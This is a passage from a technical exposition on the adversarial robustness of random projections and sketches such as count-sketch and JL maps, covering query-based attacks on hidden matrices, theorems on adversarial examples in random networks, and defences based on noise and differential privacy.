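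A designer can measure the ratio on stored feature vectors, but an attacker can still create a difficult case, because for distances the condition applies to the difference between two vectors. If an attacker edits two features, that difference has only two nonzero coordinates, even if the original vector is spread over thousands.

Making the matrix somewhat denser can remove the condition on the ratio. Freksen and colleagues describe a construction by Kane and Nelson that assigns each coordinate to a number of buckets proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε. It preserves the length of any fixed vector with as few rows as a Gaussian matrix, up to a constant factor, and takes roughly ε times as much computation.

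### Recovering large coordinates

The large coordinates that cause the worst errors are also the ones that count-sketch can recover. If y in the variance formula is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the formula shows that the estimate of x_i has variance (|x|² − x_i²)/k. A coordinate is therefore detectable if its magnitude is several times |x|/√k. For a vector of length 1 and k = 100, |x|/√k is 0.1, so a coordinate of 0.5 is easy to detect, while one of 0.01, the typical size in a vector with 10,000 coordinates, is too small to distinguish from the noise.

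Using several tables reduces the interference between large coordinates. Charikar and colleagues select the m largest items and give each table at least 8m buckets, so in any one table an item avoids the other large items with probability at least 7/8. The small items in its bucket may also be unusually large in total, or their signs may cancel too little, each with probability at most 1/8. The estimate from each table is therefore good with probability at least 5/8. The median is good whenever more than half the tables are, and the chance that half or more fail shrinks exponentially as the number of tables grows. The remaining error is at most 8√(T/k), where T is the sum of the squares of all the smaller items, so the bound does not depend on the sizes of the large ones.

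The result is stronger for sparse vectors. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) notes that a large enough count-sketch can, with high probability, exactly recover every vector with few enough nonzero coordinates. Because this guarantee covers all such vectors at once, an attacker limited to them gains nothing by choosing them adaptively.

When Larsen and colleagues sketched a vector with one nonzero coordinate, using k = 512 buckets per table, the median of just three tables had less than 1/200 of the variance of a single table. The median is wrong only if at least two of the three tables have the same collision, which has a probability of about 3/k², compared with 1/k for a single table.

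A defence cannot always use the median. A linear classifier can compute a score from each table and take the median score. But a median of several lengths is generally not the length of any one sketch vector, and Freksen and colleagues point out that applications such as nearest-neighbour search need a single vector whose distances approximate the original ones. A later network layer that takes the sketch as input has the same problem, because it receives the buckets themselves, including any bad collisions.

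### What the hash functions give away

Count-sketch is linear, so Charikar and colleagues could subtract one period's sketch from another's to find the queries whose frequency had changed most. An attacker who knows the hash functions can also use this linearity to change the input without changing the sketch.

In the worked example, coordinates 1 and 3 share bucket 1 and have opposite signs. Adding t to both changes the bucket by t − t = 0, so the vector (4+t, 0, 1+t, 0, 2, 0) has the sketch (3, 2, 0) for every t. Its true inner product with y is 6 + t, but the estimate stays at 5. The attacker can also exaggerate a change, because adding t to coordinate 1 and subtracting t from coordinate 3 raises the true inner product by t and the estimate by 2t.

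Every projection to fewer dimensions has invisible changes, which alter the input but not the output, and those of count-sketch are unusually easy to find. Any two coordinates in the same bucket can be changed so that their effects cancel, and 10,000 coordinates in 100 buckets give about 500,000 such pairs. Under a Gaussian projection with k = 100, the attacker has to solve a system of equations, and the resulting change almost surely involves at least 101 coordinates. Extra tables make two-coordinate changes rarer, because the same pair must collide in every table with the same relative sign. Three tables of 100 buckets would leave only about 12 pairs on average, although invisible changes to larger groups of coordinates would still be plentiful.

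A spammer who knew a filter's hash functions could exploit collisions in a similar way, by trying misspellings until one fell into a chosen bucket with a chosen sign. With 4 million buckets, this would take about 8 million attempts on average, which is little work for a computer. Keeping the hash functions secret prevents this direct search, but *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a query attacker can defeat the median estimate without seeing the hash functions.

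## What a projection does to a perturbation when the matrix is known or redrawn

The intuition behind projection as a defence is that an attack designed for 10,000 dimensions will fail once the model works with only 100. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) argues that compressing a network's internal features keeps the information that classification needs and weakens or removes the features an attacker has manipulated. *Random Projections for Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2021) appeals instead to the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie near surfaces of much lower dimension than the space around them. In both arguments, a projection tends to discard the perturbation.

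### A perturbation chosen without the matrix

If the attacker chooses a perturbation δ without regard to A, the distributional lemma applies to δ just as it does to x. The squared length of Aδ equals that of δ on average, with a relative standard deviation of 14% at k = 100. Before rescaling, projection onto a random 100-dimensional subspace shrinks δ to about a tenth of its length, but it shrinks x by the same factor, so the ratio of their lengths stays the same.

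Filtering out perturbations would require a matrix fitted to the data, such as one from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which real inputs vary and drops the rest. *Attack Agnostic Detection* uses random projections instead, partly because they need less computation, but they need less because they ignore the data.

The attack on the undefended model therefore still works. Suppose the attacker knows the weight vector w of the running example but not A, and moves x directly against w. The formula for the probability of a reversed sign, applied to the perturbed vector, gives the chance that the projected model returns the wrong class at k = 100:

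| Length of the step against w | True score afterwards | Chance of the wrong class after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 84% |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 98% |

The undefended model gives the right answer for steps up to 0.1 and the wrong one for longer steps. Projection makes that threshold less sharp but doesn't move it, so some attacks slightly longer than 0.1 now fail by chance and some shorter ones succeed.

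### A fixed matrix that the attacker knows

An attacker who knows A can do much better than this. The projected model's score is (Aw)·(Ax), so its gradient with respect to x is AᵀAw, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The gradient points in the direction that increases the score fastest, and its length is the change in score per unit of distance in that direction. The undefended model's gradient is w, which has length 1.

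The gradient AᵀAw has a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part along w has length |Aw|², which is 1 on average. In each of the other d−1 perpendicular directions, the gradient's component is the inner product of Aw with an independent Gaussian vector whose entries have variance 1/k, so its square averages 1/k. These components are individually small, but there are 9,999 of them, and together they contribute (d−1)/k, or about 100, to the squared length. The total, including the small variance of |Aw|², is

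mean squared length of AᵀAw = 1 + (d+1)/k.

*Randomized Subspace Nesterov Accelerated Gradient* (Omiya, Poirion and Takeda, 2026) derives the same value for an optimisation method that projects gradients at random. In the running example the value is 101, so the gradient's length is about 10. If the sketch happens to estimate the score of 0.1 correctly, the attacker can bring the estimate to zero with a step of length 0.01, a tenth of the length needed against the undefended model.

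The cosine between this gradient and w is about 0.1, so the step of 0.01 lowers the true score by about 0.001, from 0.1 to 0.099. The undefended model would still classify the perturbed input correctly, so the input is adversarial only because of the projection.

The extra sensitivity comes from the singular values of A, which are the factors by which A stretches vectors along k perpendicular directions that span its row space. A sends every vector perpendicular to the row space to zero. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, quote a standard bound for Gaussian matrices that, for entries of variance 1/k, places all the singular values between about √(d/k) − 1 and √(d/k) + 1. In the running example, this range is 9 to 11, and fewer than one matrix in 100,000 has a singular value more than 0.5 outside it.

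So A stretches its 100-dimensional row space about tenfold and erases the other 9,900 dimensions. A vector chosen without regard to A has about 1% of its squared length in the row space, so its component there is about a tenth as long as the vector, and the stretch restores the original length. The lemma depends on these two effects cancelling. An attacker who knows A can put the whole perturbation in the row space, so that A makes it about ten times longer.

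Stronger compression makes the problem worse. For d = 10,000, the next table gives typical gradient lengths and the shortest step that flips an estimated score of 0.1. The orthogonal projection in the last two columns has perpendicular rows of equal length, so all its singular values are exactly √(d/k).

| Sketch dimension k | Gaussian: gradient length | Gaussian: shortest flip | Orthogonal: gradient length | Orthogonal: shortest flip |
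|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.010 | 10.0 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.030 | 3.2 | 0.032 |
| 7,900 | 1.5 | 0.066 | 1.1 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.071 | 1.0 | 0.100 |

A Gaussian matrix increases the sensitivity even at k = d, where it compresses nothing, because its singular values are unequal. An orthogonal projection avoids this increase, but not the increase caused by compression when k < d. Omiya and colleagues prove that for any random projection that preserves inner products on average, some weight vectors have a gradient whose mean squared length is at least d/k. This bound also holds for count-sketch, where the mean squared length with one table is 1 + (d−1)/k.

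Only an attacker who can change the feature vector in every direction can exploit the full amplification. An attacker who controls only the input is limited to the feature changes that some permitted input produces. If these changes lie in an m-dimensional subspace that contains w and does not depend on A, the mean squared length of the usable gradient is 1 + (m+1)/k. With m = 50 and k = 100, the sensitivity rises by only 23%. To rely on this, a designer would need evidence that m is small for the network and that training has not adapted the features to A.

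### Large changes that leave the sketch unchanged

The erased dimensions give the attacker a second method. About 99% of the squared length of w lies in the null space of A, the set of vectors that A sends to zero. If the attacker moves x against that part of w, a step of 0.1005 brings the true score to zero and a longer one makes it negative, but the sketch of x does not change. After the longer step, the projected model still gives its old answer, although the undefended model would place the input in the other class. An attacker could use this to evade a filter by starting from an item that the filter accepts and altering it until only the undefended model would reject it.

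The attacker can also give two very different inputs the same sketch. Given feature vectors x and y, the attacker adds to y the part of x − y that lies in the row space of A. The new vector differs from x by a vector that A maps to zero, so its sketch is Ax. If x and y are perpendicular and have length 1, they are 1.41 apart, but the required change to y has length about 0.14, because the part of a typical vector in the row space has a tenth of the vector's length.

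This attack works however the later layers were trained, because they receive the same numbers for both inputs and so return the same output. For any classifier that uses only the sketch, a certified radius around y can therefore be at most about √(k/d) times the distance from y to an input that the classifier puts in another class, provided both inputs were fixed before A was drawn. In the running example, that factor is a tenth. Without the projection, the radius could approach the full distance.

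### A fresh matrix for every input

Drawing a new A for each input would prevent the attacker from knowing the row space in advance, but this is often impractical. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that a compression layer inside a trained model normally stays fixed, and so does a sketch whose users need to combine data from several places. A readout trained on sketches from one matrix is useless on sketches from another. In the running example, the designer could redraw A only by keeping the full vector w and projecting both w and x each time, which takes two million multiplications to estimate a score that 10,000 multiplications would give exactly.

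Redrawing the matrix, where possible, removes the amplification. Suppose the attacker computes the gradient for one matrix and takes a step of length 0.1 against that gradient, ten times the length that matrix would require. If the system then draws a new matrix, the score falls by only about 0.01 on average, because the gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with w, and the attack usually fails. A designer who tests only this attack will conclude that the defence is strong.

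The attacker can recover the right direction by averaging. For a Gaussian A, the average of AᵀA over many draws is the identity matrix, so the average of AᵀAw is w. Each gradient consists of w plus noise with a typical length of √((d+1)/k), which is 10 here. Averaging N independent gradients divides the length of the noise by √N:

| Gradients averaged | Length of the noise | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|
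| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

With 10,000 draws, the attacker needs a step only 0.5% longer than one taken exactly along w. Averaging over N matrices with k rows is equivalent to using one Gaussian matrix with kN rows, so the attacker in effect has a million rows, which undoes the compression. A white-box attacker who knows the distribution can simulate the draws and does not need the system's own.

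In the linear example, such an attacker can read off w. Averaging matters for nonlinear models, where the best direction depends on the input and does not appear among the weights. For these models, averaging is an instance of expectation over transformation (EOT), the general method of attacking a randomised model through its average gradient.

The attacker also doesn't need to collect all the gradients before moving, because the noise averages out over many small steps, each with a new matrix. Some optimisation methods use the same principle to save computation, replacing the full gradient at each step with its projection onto a new random subspace. Omiya and colleagues prove that an accelerated method of this kind still converges. For smooth convex functions, the expected gap to the minimum after N steps shrinks in proportion to 1/N², the same rate as with full gradients but with a larger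 constant. Their theorem assumes that the search is unconstrained, whereas an attacker usually has to stay within a set distance of the original input.

Against such an attacker, the defender has the original score plus the estimation error, and the first table in this section applies again. A larger k reduces this error, but only by bringing the defended model closer to the undefended one. Fresh matrices also give the attacker repeated chances. At k = 100, the system misclassifies the unperturbed x in 16% of draws, so ten submissions of the same input have an 82% chance of producing at least one wrong answer.

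### Networks with random weights

All the calculations so far concern a linear score. Theorems about networks with random weights suggest that using several random layers with nonlinear functions between them would not make the system harder to attack. Most of these theorems apply to networks whose weights are all independent Gaussians, as at the start of training, and whose predicted class is the sign of a single output.

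The benchmark is a linear score with a random weight vector. Its decision boundary lies about |x|/√d from an input x, or about 1% of the length of x when d = 10,000. The theorems show that nonlinear random networks have adversarial perturbations of the same size, up to constant and sometimes logarithmic factors.

Daniely and Schacham proved this for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before, so the network is a chain of random projections with ReLUs in between. For any fixed nonzero input x, an attacker who follows the gradient over a distance of |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The proof uses singular values to show that a wide Gaussian matrix can produce an output change in any direction from an input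 change of similar size, even when the ReLUs switch off a large fraction of its columns. The gradient therefore cannot become very small near x.

They also ran a small experiment with trained networks, which the theorem does not cover. The networks classified handwritten digits as even or odd, with every image scaled to length 28 so that |x|/√d equals 1. For most of the 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long.

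Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, explain why such attacks are easy to find. If x has length √d, the network's output and gradient are both about 1 in size, and the gradient barely changes within any distance much shorter than √d. The network is therefore almost linear near x, so one step of constant length along the gradient is enough to flip the output's sign. For smooth activations, the theorem allows any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLUs, the width must also exceed d by a factor of about (log d)². Bubeck and colleagues add that for ReLUs the attacker can compute one direction from the weights and reuse it for different inputs.

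Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth without requiring the layers to shrink. The narrowest layer must be wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest, but their proof uses an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers, which no real network could satisfy. The theorem therefore describes behaviour in the limit and gives no usable bound for a particular model. The result can fail when the depth grows as a suitable power of d. A random ReLU network can then compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same answer.

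Later work removed many of the restrictions. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the upper limits on width and allowed a much broader class of activations. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step also works on random convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images. Their proof assumes smooth activations, constant depth and layers that do not widen too much.

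Unlike all these models, a projection defence has only one random matrix. The closest theorem is in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025). It requires only the first layer to be random, with a distribution that does not change when the input is rotated, such as a Gaussian. The later layers can be anything, provided they are independent of the first and every activation is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Such a network gives opposite signs to x and −x, so each class covers half of any sphere around the origin. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere lies close to any given half of it, and the random first layer makes x behave like a random point. For d = 10,000, by the theorem, an adversarial perturbation of at most 13% of the length of x exists with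 99% probability, leaving aside inputs whose score is exactly zero, but the proof does not show how to find it.

The independence assumption excludes most practical defences, because designers usually train the later layers on the sketches, and even the responder in the running example uses Aw. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) analyses a fixed random first layer followed by a readout trained to fit the data exactly. It measures sensitivity as the length of the input times the length of the gradient, for outputs of size about 1, and proves that this grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many random features the model has. The theorem does not cover some activations, such as squaring, which was much less sensitive than a standard S-shaped function in the paper's experiments. It also does not apply directly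 to a projection, because the random layer expands the input instead of compressing it.

In the running example, the undefended classifier's boundary is 0.1 from x, ten times the benchmark |x|/√d = 0.01, because its weights are not random relative to x. A known projection to 100 dimensions reduces this distance to about 0.01, the same as for a classifier with random weights. In general, for k much smaller than d, the distance after projection is about ρ√k times the benchmark, where ρ is the cosine between w and x. ρ√k is also roughly the ratio of the score to its estimation error, so a sketch that is just accurate enough to classify x is only slightly more robust than a random network.

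### The protection that remains

A fixed matrix protects against an attacker who doesn't know it and can't probe it. Such an attacker chooses δ independently of A, so the accuracy guarantee for independent inputs covers x + δ as well as x. The sketched score changes by w·δ, the change in the true score, plus an error with a standard deviation of about |δ|/√k. For a perturbation of length 0.1, that error is typically 0.01, while an attacker who knew A could shift the score by 1.

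Guessing almost never finds the amplified directions. At k = 100, a perturbation chosen without knowledge of the matrix has less than a one-in-a-million chance of at least doubling in squared length, whereas directions in the row space grow about a hundredfold.

Keeping the matrix secret protects only against the weaknesses that the projection introduced. An attacker who knows w can still step against it and obtain the success rates in the first table. An attacker who trains a similar model and finds a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to w changes the true score by half the length of the step, and the sketched score by the same amount on average. Secrecy also gives no lasting protection against an attacker who can send adaptive queries, as Cohen and Stemmer's attack on length estimates shows.

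## How a hidden projection is learned from its answers, and what noise on the answers buys

An attacker who never sees the matrix A can still find the directions it stretches. Every answer contains some of the sketch's error, which depends on A. The attacker sends many random vectors and adds them up, giving each a sign taken from its answer, so that the errors accumulate while everything else averages out.

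### The signed-sum attack

*On Adaptive Distance Estimation* (Cherapanamjeri and Nelson, 2020) gives a simple version of this attack. The system stores sketches of a few points and reports an estimated distance from any query to each point. Suppose the stored points include e₁ and −e₁, where e₁ is the vector with a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere.

1. Draw a random Gaussian vector z and ask for its distances to e₁ and −e₁.
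2. If the system reports that z is closer to e₁, add z to a running total. Otherwise subtract it.
3. After r queries of this kind, submit the total as the final query.

The squares of the two estimated distances differ by 4(Az)·(Ae₁), so step 2 reveals the sign of (Az)·(Ae₁), which equals z·(AᵀAe₁). The vector AᵀAe₁ is the gradient AᵀAw of the previous section with e₁ in place of w, and A stretches it by a factor of about √(d/k). Step 2 chooses the sign of each z so that its inner product with this vector is positive. The sum therefore grows in proportion to r along AᵀAe₁, but only as √r in any other direction, because the components there partly cancel.

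The number of queries follows from these two rates. A standard Gaussian vector has a component of average size √(2/π), about 0.8, along any fixed direction. After r queries, the total has a component of about 0.8r along AᵀAe₁ and a perpendicular part of length about √(rd). When r is much smaller than d, the squared length of the total's sketch is about 1 + 0.64r/k times the true squared length. When r reaches about 1.6k, the sketch overestimates the squared length by a factor of about 2, and the length by about 1.4. The original dimension d drops out because a larger d makes the direction harder to find but also makes A stretch it more.

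Cherapanamjeri and Nelson ran the attack with d = 5,000 and k = 250. By the same calculation, the squared length should double at about 400 queries. They found that accuracy dropped drastically after a few hundred queries. *Robust Algorithms on Adaptive Inputs from Bounded Adversaries* (2023) repeats the attack with 5,000 queries on a faster JL projection, which combines random signs, a fixed matrix and a random choice of rows. It reports that these queries also become increasingly correlated with the projection.

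Only the last query depends on earlier answers, so a defender who watches for such dependence would notice nothing until the attack was complete.

The attack carries over directly to the running example, because the sign of (Aw)·(Az) is the class that the projected model returns for z. An attacker who sees only labels can send random vectors, add those in the first class, subtract those in the second, and obtain an approximation to the gradient AᵀAw. The same procedure on the undefended model approximates w equally well. But AᵀAw is ten times as long as w when k = 100, so each step moves the projected score ten times as far. The table assumes that both models start with a score of 0.1 for x:

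| Labels the attacker has seen | Cosine between the total and the gradient | Step that flips the projected model | Step that flips the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

A model with a secret projection but unprotected answers is easier to attack through its labels than a model with no projection. After 160 labels, an attacker can flip the projected model's label with a step of 0.1, the same length as the shortest step that works against the undefended model. If the system returned exact numerical scores, the attacker could recover the whole gradient in 10,000 queries, one for each coordinate.

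### Count-sketch and its median

The attack Cohen and colleagues designed for count-sketch needs even less information. The system estimates each coordinate by the median over several tables and returns a fixed-length list of the coordinates with the largest estimates, without their values.

Each query contains enough very large coordinates to fill all but one of the places on the list, two moderately large coordinates of equal size, numbered 1 and 2, and many small random entries on coordinates that no other query uses. Collisions with the small entries determine whether coordinate 1 or 2 gets the last place. The attacker keeps the small entries from every query in which coordinate 1 was left off the list. On average, these entries lower the estimate of coordinate 1 and raise that of coordinate 2. In the final query, the attacker makes coordinate 1 by far the largest and adds all the saved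 entries, which together keep it off the list.

The number of queries the attack needs is proportional to the number of tables. In simulations, the accumulated bias became as large as the ordinary noise in an estimate after about five queries per table, and quadrupling the bias took sixteen times as many queries. For a sketch with 100 tables, that is about 500 queries to match the noise and 8,000 to reach four times that level.

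Cohen and colleagues argue that parts of this attack could arise in ordinary use, since a system that combines inputs with the same label does much of what the attacker does. They also point out that the attack relies on borderline queries, so a count-sketch would be more robust if every coordinate it had to classify were either very large or clearly too small for the list.

### Adding noise to the answers

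These attacks are fast because each answer depends almost entirely on the sketch's error. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether adding noise to the answers slows them. In their experiments, each query is a fixed coordinate vector plus Gaussian noise of length about 1, so its true length is always close to √2. The responder returns only whether its estimate is above or below √2. Since the true length hardly varies, the answer almost always gives the sign of the error. The attacker multiplies each query's noise vector by this sign and adds up the results.

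Suppose the responder adds Gaussian noise to its estimate before answering, with a standard deviation t times that of the sketch's own error. The correlation between the answer and the error then falls by a factor of √(1+t²). The attacker can make up for this by sending 1+t² times as many queries, because the useful part of the attacker's total grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the rest grows as the square root of that number.

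This noise helps more when the sketch is larger. The sketch's own relative error is on the order of 1/√k, so noise of a fixed relative size σ is about σ√k times as large. It multiplies the number of queries an attack needs by about σ²k, from about k to about σ²k². It also adds an error of relative size σ to every answer given to honest users.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested sketches with k = 100, 250 and 1,000, using 20 new matrices for each setting. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 to the estimated squared length, whose true value was about 2. By the variance formula for a Gaussian projection, the highest noise level should multiply the number of queries needed by about 3 at k = 100, 6 at k = 250 and 21 at k = 1,000. The experiments agree with the general pattern, as the bias grew roughly as the square root of the number of queries, and more slowly with more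 noise or a larger sketch. Responders with little or no noise were more accurate than noisier ones at first and much less accurate later.

The attack also succeeded in cases the accompanying theorem does not cover. It worked against the AMS sketch, a projection matrix of random signs, with a responder that splits the sketch into groups, averages the squares within each group and takes the median of the averages. The theorem also requires the number of input coordinates to grow as k², but in the experiments 2k coordinates were enough.

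Noise is useful only if it grows with the length of the query. In the running example, doubling a query's length doubles its score, so an attacker could make noise of a fixed size negligible by sending very long vectors.

### Reusing copies without revealing them

These experiments show how noise slows one attack. To get a guarantee against every attack, a designer can divide the sketch into independent copies, each with its own random matrix, and use each copy to answer a single query. No earlier answer used that copy, so the query is independent of the copy's matrix, and the guarantee for independent inputs applies. The number of safe queries equals the number of copies.

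Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) showed how to reuse the copies in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*. A randomised computation on a database is differentially private if changing any one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^η, where η is a small number called the privacy loss. A looser version also allows a tiny additive change. The records are usually data about people, but here each record is the random choices behind one copy, so privacy limits what the answers reveal about any one matrix.

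For each query, the responder computes an estimate from every copy and returns a private median, a value near the middle of the estimates chosen with enough randomness that no single copy influences it much.

The guarantee rests on a theorem from the study of data analysis, where researchers also reuse data to answer new questions. If the attacker chooses a query using only private answers, the share of copies accurate on that query is within 10η of the share that would be accurate on an independent query. For example, if 90% of the copies are accurate on an independent query and η is at most 0.01, at least 80% are accurate on the attacker's query, so a value near the middle of the estimates is accurate too.

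The privacy loss η covers all the answers together. If each answer has a loss of η₀, the total after T answers is about √T·η₀, up to a logarithmic factor. The total grows with √T rather than T because the small pieces of information about a copy partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. Each answer can therefore have a loss of about η/√T. A private median with loss η₀ may be off by about 1/η₀ places in the ranking of the estimates, so it needs a number of copies proportional to 1/η₀, or √T/η. N copies can therefore answer on the order of N² queries, compared with only N if each query used a fresh copy.

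The constants are large, however. With η = 0.01, the proof requires at least 100√T copies, so it shows an advantage for reusing copies over using fresh ones only when the sketch contains more than 10,000 copies. The result shows how robustness grows with the size of the sketch, but it is a poor guide to how large a particular sketch should be.

Hassidim and colleagues also reduce the number of copies needed when the answer rarely changes. Their responder repeats its last answer while a noisy count shows that enough copies still agree with it, and computes a new private median only when they stop agreeing. The number of copies then depends on how many times the answer changes. This suits a long stream of small additions to one vector, because the vector's length can grow by 10% only a limited number of times. It does not help against an attacker who forces a new answer each time by sending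 unrelated vectors.

Treating whole copies as records is wasteful for count-sketch. A system that lists h large coordinates in each of T queries gives out Th private estimates, so it needs about √(Th) copies of size about h, or about h^1.5·√T in total. Cohen and colleagues modified the sketch and its responder so that privacy has to protect only single buckets, which reduces the total to about h√T. For h = 100, this is ten times smaller. They also showed that an attacker can defeat the same responder if its noise is removed.

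A defender can also answer each query from a randomly chosen part of the sketch. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, this also allows a number of queries quadratic in k at a fixed accuracy. Cherapanamjeri and Nelson use random selection to remove the limit on queries. They store a number of copies proportional to d and prove that, with high probability, at least 90% of them are accurate for every vector at once. The median answer from a few randomly chosen copies is therefore very likely to be accurate, whatever the attacker has already learned. In their experiment, 200 copies with 250 rows each withstood the signed-sum attack.

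Those copies have 50,000 rows in total, for vectors with 5,000 coordinates. The method makes answers faster to compute but takes slightly more storage than the original data. No compressed version could give the same guarantee, because if the copies had fewer rows in total than the vectors have coordinates, every copy would map the same nonzero vector to zero.

### Attacks that work against any responder

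The privacy-based defences leave open whether a better matrix or responder could handle many more than k² queries. Hardt and Woodruff gave the first general limit, showing that a number of queries polynomial in k defeats every linear sketch. As Ahmadian and colleagues describe it, the attack finds vectors close to the null space of A, which barely affect the sketch however long they are. The responder can change its rule between rounds of queries but not within a round. The attack uses far more than k² queries.

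*Tricking the Hashing Trick*, by Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, reduced the number of queries to about k² for count-sketch and AMS sketches. The attack works regardless of which responder answers the queries, but the vector it produces is guaranteed to fool only the standard estimator.

Ahmadian and colleagues extended the quadratic attack to every matrix. They first had to fix a flaw in the simple version. A responder that knows every query has a length of about √2 can always answer √2, which is almost always right and reveals nothing. The full attack therefore varies the size of the known signal, so that some queries are longer than others and a constant answer is often wrong.

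A responder that distinguishes long queries from short ones has to use the sketch, whose error raises some estimates and lowers others. Ahmadian and colleagues prove that the responder's answers must be correlated with that error. At a fixed accuracy, the correlation is at least about 1/k per query, up to a logarithmic factor. After r queries, the useful part of the signed sum is about r/k and the random part is about √r, so the useful part is larger once r exceeds about k².

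The attacker can prepare all these queries in a single batch. Once they are answered, either a constant fraction of the answers were wrong or the attacker has a vector on which the best estimator for those queries fails badly. The responder in use might still answer correctly on that vector, because it may not be the best estimator. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that training tends to produce an estimator that is at least locally the best for its data, so this difference may matter little for a trained model.

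### Learning which noise looks like the signal

Cohen and Stemmer remove this gap. Their attack forces errors in the answers the responder actually gives, even if it is what they call an informed responder, which has access to A, the attack algorithm, all earlier queries and answers, and the distribution of the next query. It also has unlimited computing power and can change its rule after every query. It lacks only the random draw that produced the current query, and receives just that query's sketch.

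The attack picks one of 40k + 1 coordinates at random to carry a signal near 1 and puts Gaussian noise on the other 40k. If α is the required relative accuracy, the responder must distinguish queries whose signal is at most 1 from slightly longer queries whose signal is at least 1 + α.

The sketch has too few numbers to separate the signal from the noise. Some combination of the noise coordinates, called the mimic here, has exactly the same sketch as a unit of signal. For at least 95% of the possible signal coordinates, the mimic is at most as long as the unit of signal. (The exception is a signal coordinate whose column in A is zero, and then the sketch contains no information about the signal.) If a share of the noise variance proportional to α² lies along the mimic, it shifts the apparent signal by an amount comparable to α. No responder can then reliably tell the sketches of long and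 short queries apart, although the queries' true lengths still differ because the share is too small to change them much.

The attacker doesn't know the mimic at the start and has to learn where to put the noise:

1. Spread the noise equally over all directions.
2. Send a round of queries, their number proportional to k, and count the errors. The attacker chose each signal and so knows the right answers.
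3. If the share of errors is above a target set beforehand, stop.
4. Otherwise, add up the noise vectors with signs given by the answers. Increase the noise variance in the resulting direction, reduce it in the others so that the total stays the same, and cap the share in any one direction at a level proportional to α².
5. Return to step 2.

If the responder answers inaccurately, the attacker has the errors it wanted and stops at step 3. Otherwise, the responder's accurate answers are correlated with the mimic and help the attacker at step 4.

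A clever responder can add misleading correlations, so the sum from a single round need not point towards the mimic. The proof therefore measures progress by the relative entropy between an ideal noise distribution and the current one, a quantity that is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Accurate rounds reduce it on balance. Since it starts at a known finite value and cannot fall below zero, only a limited number of rounds can be accurate. With the number of queries in each round, this gives a total of

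O(k + α²k² log(2 + α²k)),

where O(·) hides a constant factor. With a probability of at least 90%, the attack ends with a round whose share of errors exceeds the target, which can be any constant below one half. No attack can force a share above one half by more than chance, because the responder could answer by tossing a coin.

Because of the factor α², the attack needs fewer queries when the answers are more accurate. When α is about 1/√k, a number of queries proportional to k is enough. This is the case in the running example, where k = 100 and α = 0.1, but the attacker needs to add little error there because the estimated length already has a standard deviation of about 7% for a vector independent of the projection.

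The paper is an October 2026 preprint. Cohen and Stemmer state that they used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help write and improve the proofs, and that they take responsibility for the content. Until other researchers have checked the proofs, the exact bound is less certain than the older results.

### How close the defences come to the limit

Cohen and Stemmer also prove that the main term α²k² is close to the best any attack can achieve in two settings. In the first, the responder is told the mean and covariance of the noise in each query (the covariance describes how much the noise varies in each direction). A fixed Gaussian projection can then withstand a number of queries proportional to α²k². This result covers attacks whose queries are a signal plus noise, provided that the total amount of noise varies little and α is at least a constant times 1/√k.

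In the second, the responder receives no such information but remembers earlier queries and answers. It can withstand about α²k² adaptive queries of any kind, up to logarithmic factors, when k exceeds about 1/α⁴. This result depends on an unpublished 2026 manuscript by Xin Lyu. One copy of the responder must also handle all the queries in order, so they cannot be divided among independent copies on several servers.

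For responders with neither memory nor information about the query distribution, the best known guarantee is still α⁴k² queries, which comes from the private median. A copy needs about 1/α² rows to reach accuracy α, so a sketch with k rows contains about α²k copies, and the private median can answer about the square of that number of queries. It is an open question whether such a responder can do better.

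The table gives the results for a fixed accuracy, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors:

| Result | Setting | Queries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy for each query | JL or AMS sketch in independent copies | about k | All answers stay accurate |
| Hassidim and colleagues | Private median over reused copies | about k² | All answers stay accurate |
| Cherapanamjeri and Nelson | JL with the standard estimator | about k | A vector whose estimated length is wrong |
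| Cohen and colleagues | Count-sketch with the median | about the number of tables | A vector whose largest coordinate is missing from the list |
| Hardt and Woodruff | Any matrix; rule fixed within a round | polynomial in k | A distribution of queries with many errors |
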